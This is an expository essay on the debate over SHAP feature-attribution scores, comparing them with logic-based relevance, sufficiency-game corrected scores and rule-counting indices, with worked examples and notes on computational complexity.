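The basic argument for relevance, given earlier, is that a sufficient set stays sufficient without its irrelevant features. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that if we fix the features of any AXp, the prediction stays the same whatever value an irrelevant feature takes. This is weaker than it looks, because an AXp guarantees the prediction whatever values the features outside it take, even if those features are relevant. For x1 OR x2 at (1,1), fixing x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x2 is, yet x2 is relevant. An irrelevant feature differs because it can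 be removed from any sufficient set that contains it, and the set will still be sufficient.

An adversarial example is an input that is close to the original but gets a different prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva measure closeness by the number of features that differ. They set no limit on this number, but they require the set of changed features to be minimal, meaning that changing only some of them can't alter the prediction. They prove that a feature appears in at least one such set exactly when it is relevant.

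One half of the proof starts with a set of changes that alters the prediction and includes an irrelevant feature. The prediction can change when the changed features are free to vary, so those features contain a CXp. No CXp includes an irrelevant feature, so a smaller set of changes, limited to the features in that CXp, can alter the prediction without changing the irrelevant feature.

Their first example has three features. The output is 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, the output is 3 when x3 = 1, 2 when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, and 0 when both are 0. At (1,0,0) the prediction is 1, and the four inputs with x1 = 0 have a different output.

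| Input | Output | Features changed | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 1 and 2 | No |
| (0,0,1) | 3 | 1 and 3 | No |
| (0,1,1) | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | No |

Changing x1 is both necessary and sufficient to change the prediction. The SHAP scores of features 1, 2 and 3 are −1/24, −1/6 and −7/24, so the only feature that has to change ranks last by absolute value. These scores depend on the numbers used as class labels. The earlier Boolean example of I5 also ranks an irrelevant feature first, but it doesn't have this weakness.

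The result about adversarial examples gives relevance a practical meaning, because someone who wants a different decision, or who fears that an attacker could obtain one, never needs to consider changes to an irrelevant feature. The result isn't independent evidence for relevance, though, since a minimal set of changes is the same thing as a CXp.

### What did Štrumbelj and Kononenko mean by influence?

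In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the scores also fail by the standard of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced them and said that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0. Every case of I1 contradicts this if "influence" means being needed for the particular prediction, but none of the Boolean cases do if it means affecting the model's output anywhere.

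Most of what Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote supports the second reading. The sentence about influence explains the null player axiom. Their stated goal was to explain the difference between the prediction for an instance and the expected prediction when no feature values are known. They describe the method as dividing this difference fairly among the feature values, according to their contributions across all possible sub-coalitions.

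Štrumbelj and Kononenko also use the word "irrelevant" differently from the critics. In Monks1, one of their test datasets, the class is 1 if the first two attributes are equal or the fifth is 1. They call the other three attributes irrelevant because the class never depends on them. In an instance where the first two attributes differ and the fifth is 1, the only minimal rule uses only the fifth attribute. The first two are then also irrelevant by the critics' definition, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko don't call them that.

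Other passages suggest the narrower reading. One says that the explanation for a decision tree that classifies animals reveals that the tree predicts a bird "because it has feathers". Another says that a feature value with a larger contribution has a larger influence on the model's prediction. A reader could reasonably conclude that the highest-ranked features are the reasons for the prediction.

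The two groups also interpret the sign differently. Štrumbelj and Kononenko take a positive contribution to mean that a feature value helps increase the model's output, and a negative one that it helps decrease it. Huang and Marques-Silva write that a positive or negative value indicates that the feature can contribute to changing the prediction. The counterexamples refute the second, stronger claim, but the 2010 paper proved only the first. The quotation is therefore evidence of a loose description of the scores, not of a failed guarantee.

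### Explaining the gap from the average

The most direct objection to the test is that SHAP scores explain why the prediction differs from the average output, not what guarantees it. Janzing and colleagues relied on this idea when they defended a score of 0 for a feature at its average value.

An explanation of the gap between a prediction and the average prediction should include evidence against the predicted outcome. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open their paper with a Titanic passenger whose chance of survival was 67% according to a simple probabilistic model, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female greatly increased her predicted chance, while being an adult and being in third class both reduced it. The explanation lists all three facts, including the two that made the predicted outcome less likely.

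A minimal rule leaves such facts out. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a steady income (x1 = 1) or a guarantor (x2 = 1), and an applicant has only a guarantor. This is the earlier case of x1 OR x2 at (0,1), where feature 1 is irrelevant but scores −1/8. The score corresponds to the fact that the lender approved this applicant despite the lack of a steady income, which someone checking the lender's policy might well want to know. The I5 example can be read the same way. The prediction is 0 despite x4 = 1, which doubles the chance of class 1 when the other three features don't determine the prediction.

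The critics replied earlier that an irrelevant feature plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. That is right about this applicant, since giving her an income would not change the decision. But the word "despite" concerns how the lender treats applicants it knows less about.

This defence requires whoever presents the scores to show their signs, because a ranking by absolute value can put a feature that counted against the prediction at the top of a list headed "importance". The defence also works only for someone who wants to know why the prediction differs from the average. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that the definition of the scores is purely axiomatic and that no proof connects them to any specific property of explanations, although they admit that such properties may be hard to define. Efficiency guarantees that the scores account for the whole difference from the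 average, but it gives no reason to think that this difference is what a rejected applicant or a doctor wants explained.

### One input in two million

Relevance has its own weakness, which is that it ignores how many inputs make a feature necessary. The following example isn't from the papers. Take the function

x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR … OR x21)

at the instance where all 21 features are 1. The prediction is 1. A guarantee needs x1 = 1 and one other feature with value 1, so there are 20 AXps: {1,2}, {1,3} and so on up to {1,21}. All 21 features are relevant.

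Fixing x1 = 1 alone almost guarantees the prediction. The output can then be 0 only if the other 20 features are all 0, which has probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. Fixing any one of the other features leaves the chance of class 1 at 1/2, because x1 is still unknown.

| | Feature 1 | Each of features 2 to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant? | Yes | Yes |
| AXps that include it | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
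| Chance of class 1 if only this feature is fixed | 1 − 2^−20 | 1/2 |
| SHAP score | 0.49999998 | 0.000000025 |

Feature 2 adds 2^−21 if it enters first, which has probability 1/21. It adds 2^−20 if it enters second, directly after feature 1, which has probability 1/420. Otherwise it adds nothing. Feature 2's score is therefore 11/420 × 2^−20, about a twenty-millionth of feature 1's score.

The SHAP scores pass the critics' test here, since every relevant feature has a nonzero score. They also separate feature 1 from the rest, which relevance can't do. Counting the AXps that include each feature also ranks feature 1 first, but by a factor of only 20.

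Features 2 to 21 are relevant only because of one input out of 2,097,152, the one with x1 = 1 and zeros everywhere else. If that input could never occur, {1} would be the only AXp and the other 20 features would be irrelevant, so under the test, their scores should be exactly 0. But if the remaining inputs were equally likely, the SHAP scores would change by less than a millionth.

The example also weakens the connection with adversarial examples. The minimal sets of changes are {1} and {2, 3, …, 21}. People usually take an adversarial example to be a nearby input, but the second set changes 20 of the 21 features. The closest adversarial example changes only feature 1. Huang and Marques-Silva's result shows that even the closest adversarial examples never change irrelevant features, but they may also leave a relevant feature unchanged.

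Some critics now accept part of this objection. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, write that tests of sufficiency are too restricted and measure importance only coarsely. If two sets of features both fail to guarantee the prediction, the test treats them alike, even if one rules out many more adversarial examples than the other. Huang and colleagues propose counting the adversarial examples each set excludes.

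Their example has three features, with x1 and x3 taking the values 0, 1 and 2, and x2 taking the values 0 and 1. The output is 1 if x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. It is also 1 whenever x3 = 2, except at (1,0,2). All other outputs are 0. At the instance (2,1,2), the prediction is 1, and any two of the three features guarantee it. The rules therefore treat the features identically. There are seven minimal adversarial examples:

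| Features changed | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1,0,2) |
| 1 and 3 | (0,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) |
| 2 and 3 | (2,0,0), (2,0,1) |

Fixing a feature excludes every example in which its value changes. Fixing x3 excludes six of the seven examples, fixing x1 excludes five, and fixing x2 excludes three. Ranking the features by this count gives the order x3, x1, x2, which the rules don't provide. Fixing an irrelevant feature still excludes no examples.

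This refinement gives some weight to how many inputs would overturn a prediction, which relevance alone doesn't measure. It doesn't fully solve the problem in the 21-feature function, which has two minimal adversarial examples, one with only x1 changed and one with all the other features changed. Fixing x1 excludes the first and fixing x2 excludes the second, yet fixing x1 makes the prediction almost certain, while fixing x2 leaves it at even odds.

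### Rules that hold with high probability

Another way to take account of probability is to relax the guarantee, as *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* does. A set of features is sufficient at level δ if the predicted class has probability at least δ when those features are fixed and the others vary at random. At δ = 1, if every input has nonzero probability, this is the ordinary definition. A lower δ gives shorter rules that sometimes fail.

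For the 21-feature function, the set {1} is sufficient at every level up to 1 − 2^−20. At a level of 0.95 it is also the only minimal set, so features 2 to 21 appear in no minimal set. Someone who can tolerate an error of one in a million can use the rule IF x1 = 1 THEN the prediction is almost certainly 1.

This definition falls between the two sides' positions. Like SHAP scores, it depends on how probable the inputs are, and like relevance, it depends on which features are needed to secure the prediction. It can therefore show whether the counterexamples depend on requiring an absolute guarantee. The table applies the definition to five earlier cases, with all inputs equally likely.

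| Function and instance | Feature | Relevant at δ = 1? | SHAP score | Levels at which a minimal set includes the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector function at (1,0,1) | 3 | No | 1/8 | None |
| Selector function at (1,1,1) | 1 | Yes | 0 | Above 3/4 |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1) | 2 | No | −1/24 | Above 5/8, up to 3/4 |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1) | 3 | No | 1/12 | None |
| I5 function at (1,1,1,1) | 4 | No | 11/64 | None |

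The earlier example of I6, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1), no longer looks like an error if a sufficient set only has to make the class probable. The chance of class 0 is 5/8 when nothing is fixed and 3/4 when x2 = 0 is fixed. If the required probability is 0.7, {2} is a minimal sufficient set, so feature 2 has some claim to credit and its score of −1/24 has the right sign.

The switch's score of 0 at (1,1,1) is an error only at levels above 3/4. At a level of 0.7, fixing either x2 or x3 is enough, and no minimal set includes the switch.

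The strongest counterexample holds at every probability threshold. In the I5 function, fixing x4 = 1 never makes class 0 more probable. Dropping feature 4 from any set therefore leaves the probability at least as high, so no minimal set can include it. The same argument applies to feature 3 of the selector function at (1,0,1). Defenders of Shapley values therefore can't attribute these cases to the strictness of the logical guarantee, and have to argue that evidence against a prediction belongs in its explanation.

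The relaxed definition also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose δ, and the choice can exclude a feature that matters. For the selector function at (1,0,1), fixing x2 = 0 gives class 0 a probability of 3/4. When δ = 3/4, {2} is the only minimal set, so feature 1 is excluded even though changing x1 alone would reverse the prediction.

Fixing more features can also make a set less sufficient. In the earlier selector example at (1,1,1), fixing x1 = 1 after x3 = 1 lowered the chance of class 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. This can't happen with ordinary sufficient sets. The simple procedure that finds a minimal set by removing features one at a time assumes that adding features never makes a set less sufficient, so it can stop too early when the guarantee is only probabilistic.

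### Does a record of useful results answer the critics?

Some researchers defend SHAP by pointing to its practical success. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* quotes a 2025 paper by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that certain studies have pointed out limitations. But they write that researchers have used SHAP extensively because of "its demonstrated effectiveness", and that it has contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business. They add that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025.

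The critics answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They also argue that the most significant conclusions in the many publications that build on the SHAP tool need to be reassessed.

Their answer addresses the citations but not the discoveries. If a researcher uses SHAP to find a promising gene or material and then confirms it experimentally, the experiment supports the conclusion whether or not the scores agreed with any rule. A method that only suggests hypotheses can be useful even if it often ranks features badly. This defence doesn't cover a bank explaining a refusal or a hospital explaining a diagnosis, because the explanation is itself the result and no later experiment corrects it.

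User reports are weak evidence in such cases. Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that oncologists found their explanations very useful. In their example, a model predicts that a patient's breast cancer will probably not recur, mostly because few lymph nodes tested positive, although the high proportion of positive nodes among those removed counts against the prediction. A doctor may find this explanation plausible and helpful, but that doesn't show that the scores describe the model correctly.

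Another response is to keep the scores but interpret them more carefully. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* cites several papers that recommend having domain experts assess SHAP's results or adding further interpretation. One is a position paper by Sebastian Bordt, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, whose title calls for rethinking explainable machine learning as applied statistics.

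The comparison with statistics suits SHAP scores. A mean can be correct without describing any member of the group, and that doesn't refute it. Likewise, the switch's score of 0 in the selector function correctly summarizes effects that cancel, and it misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the switch has no effect. The critics object that this kind of expert assessment is error-prone for complex models. The objection has force, because an expert who can't see the model's rules has no easy way to notice that a high-ranking feature is irrelevant. But someone who only wants to know whether a particular change would alter the decision doesn't need scores and can run the model on the changed input.

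Reviewers have given the critics' work a mixed reception. NeurIPS, which had published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose the rejection in the paper and recommend that readers look at the public reviews and discussion. In 2024, *Communications of the ACM* and the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* published related papers by the two researchers.

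Researchers could test whether SHAP scores mislead people in the ordinary sense by giving people the scores for models with known rules and asking which changes would alter the prediction. If people often chose irrelevant features, the scores would be misleading in the ordinary sense as well as in the critics' technical sense. Popularity and peer review don't settle this question. The counterexamples establish what the scores are, and the experiments in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* compare rankings produced by two tools, so neither shows how people interpret the scores.

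## Can Shapley values be redefined so that they agree with the rules?

Shapley values can be made to agree with the rules by defining a coalition's worth as 1 if it is a sufficient set, meaning that it guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In this game, called the sufficiency game, a feature's Shapley value is its corrected SHAP score, which is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The critics proposed the game in 2024, about a year after they had called such a repair unlikely.

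### How the critics changed their position

In the *Inadequacy* paper of February 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva considered whether valuing coalitions differently could fix the scores. They thought this unlikely for d-DNNF circuits, because scores that respected relevance would reveal which features are relevant, and deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for these circuits. They concluded that either no corrected definition exists or it is unlikely to be computable in polynomial time, unless P = NP.

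Their argument supports only the second possibility, since a definition can be correct and still hard to compute. The same paper contains most of what is needed to redefine Shapley values. It defines a "sufficiency function", which outputs 1 when the fixed features guarantee the prediction, and shows that a feature is relevant exactly when this function depends on it. Using that function as the worth of a coalition gives the sufficiency game. Huang and Marques-Silva didn't take this step in 2023. They instead proposed counting how often each feature occurs in AXps.

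In 2024, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the failures come solely from the games that earlier researchers had used. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, published in January 2025, the same three researchers write that the negative results might seem to show that Shapley values have no place in explanation, but they argue for keeping them with a new game. They still want users to abandon the existing SHAP scores wherever rigour is paramount.

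### The sufficiency game

The new game comes from the study of voting. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by the chance that the voter is critical to a winning coalition. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply this measure to classifiers. They treat a set of fixed features as a coalition, which wins if it is sufficient for the prediction.

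Suppose we fix the features one at a time, in random order, at their values in the instance. The prediction can change before any features are fixed, because the classifier is not constant, but it can't change once they all are. So in every order, there is exactly one feature whose fixing rules out any further change in the prediction. A feature's corrected score is the probability that it is that feature. The scores are therefore never negative, and they always add up to 1.

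The proof that the score is 0 exactly for irrelevant features starts from the fact that adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. A feature's contribution to a coalition is therefore either 0 or 1.

Suppose feature i contributes 1 to some coalition S. Then S is not sufficient, but S with i added is. We can shrink the larger set to an AXp by dropping unnecessary features. This AXp must contain i, because otherwise it would lie inside S and make S sufficient. So feature i is relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore contributes 0 to every coalition and scores 0.

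Conversely, suppose feature i is relevant, so it belongs to some AXp. The other features in that AXp are not sufficient without i, so i contributes 1 when it joins them. Every coalition has a positive weight and no contribution is negative, so i's score is positive.

A feature is thus irrelevant exactly when it is a null player in the sufficiency game. The null player axiom then gives every irrelevant feature a score of 0, as the critics wanted. All eight issues also disappear, since each requires either an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score or a relevant feature with a score of 0.

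### The selector function again

At (1,0,1) the sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,2,3}. At (1,1,1) they are {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. For each feature, the table lists the coalitions that it makes sufficient, with the usual weights for three players.

| Instance | Feature | Completes the guarantee when it joins | Corrected score | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | 1 | {2}, {2,3} | 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 | −1/4 |
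| (1,0,1) | 2 | {1}, {1,3} | 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 | −3/8 |
| (1,0,1) | 3 | none | 0 | 1/8 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | {2} | 1/6 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 2 | {1}, {3}, {1,3} | 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 3/8 |
| (1,1,1) | 3 | {2} | 1/6 | 1/8 |

The switch no longer scores 0 at (1,1,1), because its two opposite effects no longer cancel. Adding the switch to {2} guarantees the prediction, so it counts 1. Adding it to {3} counts 0, because the prediction can still change, as it could before.

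The same calculation repairs the other examples. One is a new decision tree with four Boolean features and the numeric classes 0, 1, 4 and 8, which Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé use in the *Rekindled* paper. At (1,1,1,1), its only rule is IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN the prediction is 1, yet x1 and x2 both have SHAP scores of 0.

| Function and instance | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
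| I4 function at (0,0,1,1) | −1/8, −1/3, 1/12, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 0, 1/6 |
| I5 function at (1,1,1,1) | −23/192 (three times), 11/64 | 1/3 (three times), 0 |
| College tree at (1,1,2) | 0, 1/12, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tree with classes 0, 1, 4 and 8 at (1,1,1,1) | 0, 0, −1/24, −5/24 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |

For the nine-feature function that resembles xd6, feature 5 completes the guarantee if at least one of features 1 to 3 and at least one of features 7 to 9 have entered before it. Its score is therefore 9/14, or about 0.643. Features 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 get 5/84 each, or about 0.060. Features 4 and 6, which had ranked second, get 0.

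### The same scores from contrastive explanations

One could define the opposite game, in which a set of features is worth 1 if freeing it allows the prediction to change. Létoffé and colleagues prove in the 2025 conference version of *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that this game gives every feature the same score as the sufficiency game does.

The probabilities match because every order of fixing the features has exactly one reversal, in which we free them one at a time. If a feature completes the guarantee when we fix the features in some order, then freeing that same feature in the reverse order is what first allows the prediction to change.

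The selector function at (1,1,1) confirms this. Its CXps are {2} and {1,3}. Feature 2 makes it possible to change the prediction when it joins the empty set, {1} or {3}, with total weight 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. Features 1 and 3 each make it possible only when they join the other, with weight 1/6. A feature's corrected score is therefore the same whether the question is "why this prediction?" or "why not another?" Scores that count AXps lack this property, because an instance can have many AXps and few CXps, or the reverse.

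### What the critics require of a game

The *Trustable* paper by Létoffé and colleagues sets out three properties that a game for explanation should have.

The first is independence from class labels, which means that renaming the outputs should not change the scores. A stronger version requires that the scores also stay the same when other outputs are merged into one, as long as the predicted output stays distinct from all of them. The expected-value game fails even the weaker version. In the two-feature example with classes 0, 3 and 4, renaming class 4 to 5 changed feature 1's score from 0 to −3/8. Its corrected score is 1 under either name.

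The second property is agreement with relevance, which the proof above established for the sufficiency game. The third is that the game must work when the classes are not numbers, such as "bird" and "fish", which cannot be averaged.

Létoffé and colleagues also define a similarity game, which has only the first and third properties. The value of a coalition is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the coalition's features are fixed and the others vary. For the classes 0, 3 and 4 at (1,1), that probability is 1/2 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed and 1/2 with x2 fixed. The relevant feature, x1, therefore scores 1/2 and the irrelevant feature, x2, scores 0, so the error disappears.

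But for a Boolean classifier, the probability of keeping a prediction of 1 is the average output, and the probability of keeping a prediction of 0 is 1 minus that average. The similarity game therefore gives the same scores as SHAP, with the signs flipped when the prediction is 0, so every Boolean counterexample still holds.

| Game | Independent of class labels | Agrees with relevance | Works without numbers |
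|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value | No | No | No |
| Similarity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table supports the sufficiency game less than it appears to, because Létoffé and colleagues chose the properties to target the failures they had already reported. One of these properties, agreement with relevance, is the original test restated as a requirement. The proof shows that Shapley values can pass that test, but it gives no new reason to accept relevance as a measure of importance to someone who had rejected it.

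### What the repair gives up

Corrected scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. For x1 OR x2 at (0,1), feature 1's SHAP score of −1/8 showed that the lender approved the applicant despite her lack of a steady income. The corrected scores, 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, don't show this.

The corrected scores also no longer explain the gap between the prediction and the average, because they add up to 1 for every instance and every model. A prediction far above the average gets the same total as one close to it. This matters little for a classifier with named classes, but for a regression model the scores no longer show the size of each feature's effect. For the model 100x1 + x2 at (1,1), the SHAP scores are 50 and 1/2. The corrected scores are both 1/2, because both features must be fixed to guarantee an output of exactly 101.

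A tolerance can separate the two features, but only abruptly. If outputs that differ by at most 1 count as the same, x1 = 1 alone is sufficient, and the scores become 1 and 0. For this model at (1,1), no tolerance below 100 gives scores between these and the scores without a tolerance.

The choice of tolerance affects even the main example in the *Trustable* paper, the two-feature regression tree. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.5 and list {1} as the only AXp at (1,1). But at exactly that tolerance, feature 2 is also relevant, as noted earlier, and the corrected scores are 1/2 and 1/2. The intended scores of 1 and 0 require a tolerance below 0.5.

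The third property lost is additivity across models. In the expected-value game, a coalition's worth under the sum of two models is the sum of its worths under each, so the models' SHAP scores add too. For example, if a forest averages the outputs of its trees, its SHAP scores are the averages of the trees' scores. Corrected scores don't combine this way, as a small case at (1,1) shows.

| Model | Output at (1,1) | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
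|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| −x2 | −1 | 0, −1/2 | 0, 1 |
| Sum of the two, which is x1 | 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 |

The SHAP scores in the first two rows add up to those in the third. The second model cancels the first model's use of x2, so their SHAP scores for feature 2 have opposite signs. The corrected scores of the first two models add up to 1/2 for feature 1 and 3/2 for feature 2, which would suggest that feature 2 matters most in the third model, even though that model ignores it.

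In exchange, the corrected scores do not depend on how often each input occurs. The dispute over whether to use conditional or interventional averages does not arise, because the scores do not require averaging over the missing features. The user only has to decide which inputs are possible.

### Scores that count rules

Other researchers abandoned the Shapley value and computed scores directly from the list of AXps. In the 2023 *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed ranking features by how often they occur in AXps, with more weight for smaller AXps, but gave no formula.

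Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, supplied three:

- The Holler-Packel index is the number of AXps that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts the AXps that contain the feature, but an AXp with k features counts only 1/k.
- The Responsibility index is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature.

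Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey had independently proposed two scores under the name formal feature attribution. According to Biradar and colleagues, these correspond exactly to the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices.

Biradar and colleagues motivate their work with a lender who approves an applicant who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all of these conditions, the AXps are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Biradar and colleagues argue that the credit score is more relevant than age because it is enough by itself. The Deegan-Packel and Responsibility indices both give the credit score 1 and age 1/2. But the Holler-Packel index, the third they propose, gives all four features a score of 1 because each occurs in one AXp, so it does not reflect the distinction that motivated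 the work. The corrected SHAP scores are 5/12 for the credit score and 1/12 for age.

Létoffé and colleagues give a worse case for the Holler-Packel index in *Feature Importance Scores*. The AXps are {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Features 2 to 5 each occur in two AXps and feature 1 in one, so the index ranks feature 1 below them, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction. The Deegan-Packel index ranks feature 1 first, with a score of 1 against 2/5 for each of features 2 to 5. The corrected scores also rank it first, with 17/21 against 3/70.

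All three indices give 0 to irrelevant features and positive scores to relevant ones. Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the first two is the only score that satisfies a particular set of four properties. The two sets share three properties: symmetry, a score of 0 for any feature in no AXp, and minimal monotonicity. Minimal monotonicity means that a feature's score must not fall when the feature keeps all its AXps and gains others, and must stay the same when its AXps do, even if the rest of the model changes. The two sets differ only in the fourth property, which fixes the total of the scores.

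They also prove that no score can have the three shared properties and always add up to 1. A short example shows why. For the function x1 at (1,1), feature 2 must score 0, so feature 1 must score 1. For x1 OR x2 at (1,1), the only AXp containing feature 1 is still {1}, so feature 1 must still score 1. By symmetry, feature 2 also scores 1, and the total is 2.

Corrected SHAP scores always add up to 1, so they must break one of the conditions. They break minimal monotonicity, because feature 1's score falls from 1 to 1/2 in this example. Whether that is a fault depends on what a score should express. Adding a second sufficient reason leaves the first just as good, but makes it decisive less often.

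Biradar and colleagues also tested their indices against an attack designed to hide bias. They used data on 6,172 criminal defendants and a classifier that relied on race for realistic inputs but on two unrelated features for inputs that looked artificial. SHAP, which evaluates many artificial inputs, ranked race first for only 41.6% of the test cases. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices did so for 86.7% and the Responsibility index for 94.6%. However, the Responsibility index produced many ties and also ranked each unrelated feature first for about 61% of cases. The test shows that these indices resist one deliberate attack, but it is weak evidence about how they perform on models that were not designed to deceive.

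### Shapley scores built from changes

In August 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed scores that return to the Shapley formula, with a game based on the adversarial examples that each coalition excludes. Each CXp's weight is the number of minimal adversarial examples that change exactly its features. A coalition's worth is the total weight of the CXps that share at least one feature with it, divided by the number of CXps.

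When features enter this game in a random order, each member of a CXp is equally likely to enter first and receive the CXp's weight, so the Shapley value splits that weight equally among the members. A feature's score is the sum of its shares. This is the Deegan-Packel index again, computed from CXps instead of AXps, with a weight for each CXp and division by the number of CXps.

In their three-feature example at (2,1,2), the CXps {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} have weights 1, 4 and 2, which give features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. The corrected SHAP scores are all 1/3, because any two features are sufficient. Huang and colleagues also define a version with the Banzhaf index, which gives the same numbers here because every CXp has two members.

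### One applicant, four rankings

All of these scores agree with relevance, but they can rank the relevant features very differently. We can compare them using an example that Létoffé and colleagues originally raised as an objection to the Responsibility index. They gave only a list of AXps, but the following lending rule produces them.

A lender approves anyone who has either a steady income (feature 1) and collateral (feature 8), or a guarantor (feature 2) and at least two of five references (features 3 to 7). One applicant has all eight features. The AXps are {1,8} and the ten sets that combine feature 2 with two references. (The published list has {2,5,6} twice, evidently in place of {2,6,7}.) Each of the 12 CXps combines feature 1 or 8 with either feature 2 or four of the references, and each has weight 1.

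| Score | Guarantor (2) | Income (1) and collateral (8), each | References (3 to 7), each | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 10 | 1 | 4 | Guarantor, references, income and collateral |
| Deegan-Packel | 10/3 | 1/2 | 4/3 | Guarantor, references, income and collateral |
| Responsibility | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Income and collateral, then all others tied |
| Corrected SHAP score | 5/14 ≈ 0.357 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 | 11/210 ≈ 0.052 | Guarantor, income and collateral, references |
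| Shapley score from CXps | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 2/15 ≈ 0.133 | References, income and collateral, guarantor |

The five scores produce four rankings, and the guarantor comes first in three rows and last in one. Létoffé and colleagues consider it apparent that the guarantor matters more than income, since the guarantor appears in ten AXps of size three while income appears in one of size two. Their conclusion follows only if one already accepts that a feature's importance should be measured by counting the AXps that contain it.

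Shapley's axioms don't settle the question either. The sum of two sufficiency games gives all the features together a worth of 2, so it is never a sufficiency game, and the additivity axiom places no constraint on scores within this class. Dividing the Deegan-Packel index by the number of AXps gives a score that adds up to 1, treats interchangeable features equally and gives null players 0, so it satisfies every Shapley axiom that applies to these games. The objection in the *Rekindled* paper that the rule-counting scores "are not based on Shapley values" is therefore a weak reason to reject them.

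A better reason is that the score fits the question. The corrected SHAP score suits a loan officer who checks documents in no particular order and wants to know which one is most likely to settle the decision. The Holler-Packel index, divided by the number of AXps, is the chance that a rule picked at random includes the feature. It would suit applicants who received one rule at random, but it depends heavily on how finely someone has divided the features. For example, the references outrank income only because five interchangeable references can form ten pairs. The Responsibility index suits someone who will read only the shortest rule that includes a feature.

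The score built from CXps suits an applicant who worries about losing the loan, but only if we limit how many features can change. Ten of the 12 CXps involve losing four references along with the income or the collateral, which is unlikely, and because of these ten, the references score highest. If we count only changes to at most two features, the remaining CXps are {1,2} and {2,8}. The guarantor then scores 1/2, and income and collateral score 1/4 each. This ranking is more useful to her, although the five references score 0 even though the rules use them.

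## What do scores that respect relevance cost to compute, and how does the SHAP tool compare?

Corrected SHAP scores agree with the rules, but they can be much harder to compute than SHAP scores. On d-DNNF circuits, exact SHAP scores take polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm for corrected scores would prove that P = NP, which most researchers believe is false. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

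### Exact SHAP scores on d-DNNF circuits

A Boolean circuit combines features through AND, OR and NOT gates. In a d-DNNF circuit, NOT applies only to single features, the inputs of an AND gate never share a feature, and the inputs of an OR gate are never 1 at the same time. The selector function, (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3), has this form.

These restrictions make averages easy to compute. If the features are independent, an AND gate's average is the product of its inputs' averages, and an OR gate's average is their sum. With only x3 = 1 fixed, the selector function's average is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, as in the earlier table.

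This gives the worth of one coalition, but n features have 2^n coalitions. An algorithm can avoid listing them all because the Shapley weight depends only on a coalition's size, so the total worth of all coalitions of each size is enough. These totals can also be computed gate by gate with multiplication and addition, and the algorithm stores at most n + 1 numbers per gate.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that computing exact SHAP scores on these circuits takes polynomial time. The result holds whenever the features are independent, even if they have more than two values. Dropping either the AND restriction or the OR restriction makes the problem #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

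This hardness comes from the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average output. Anyone who has all the scores can therefore work out the average, and from it the number of inputs with output 1. So computing the scores is at least as hard as counting those inputs.

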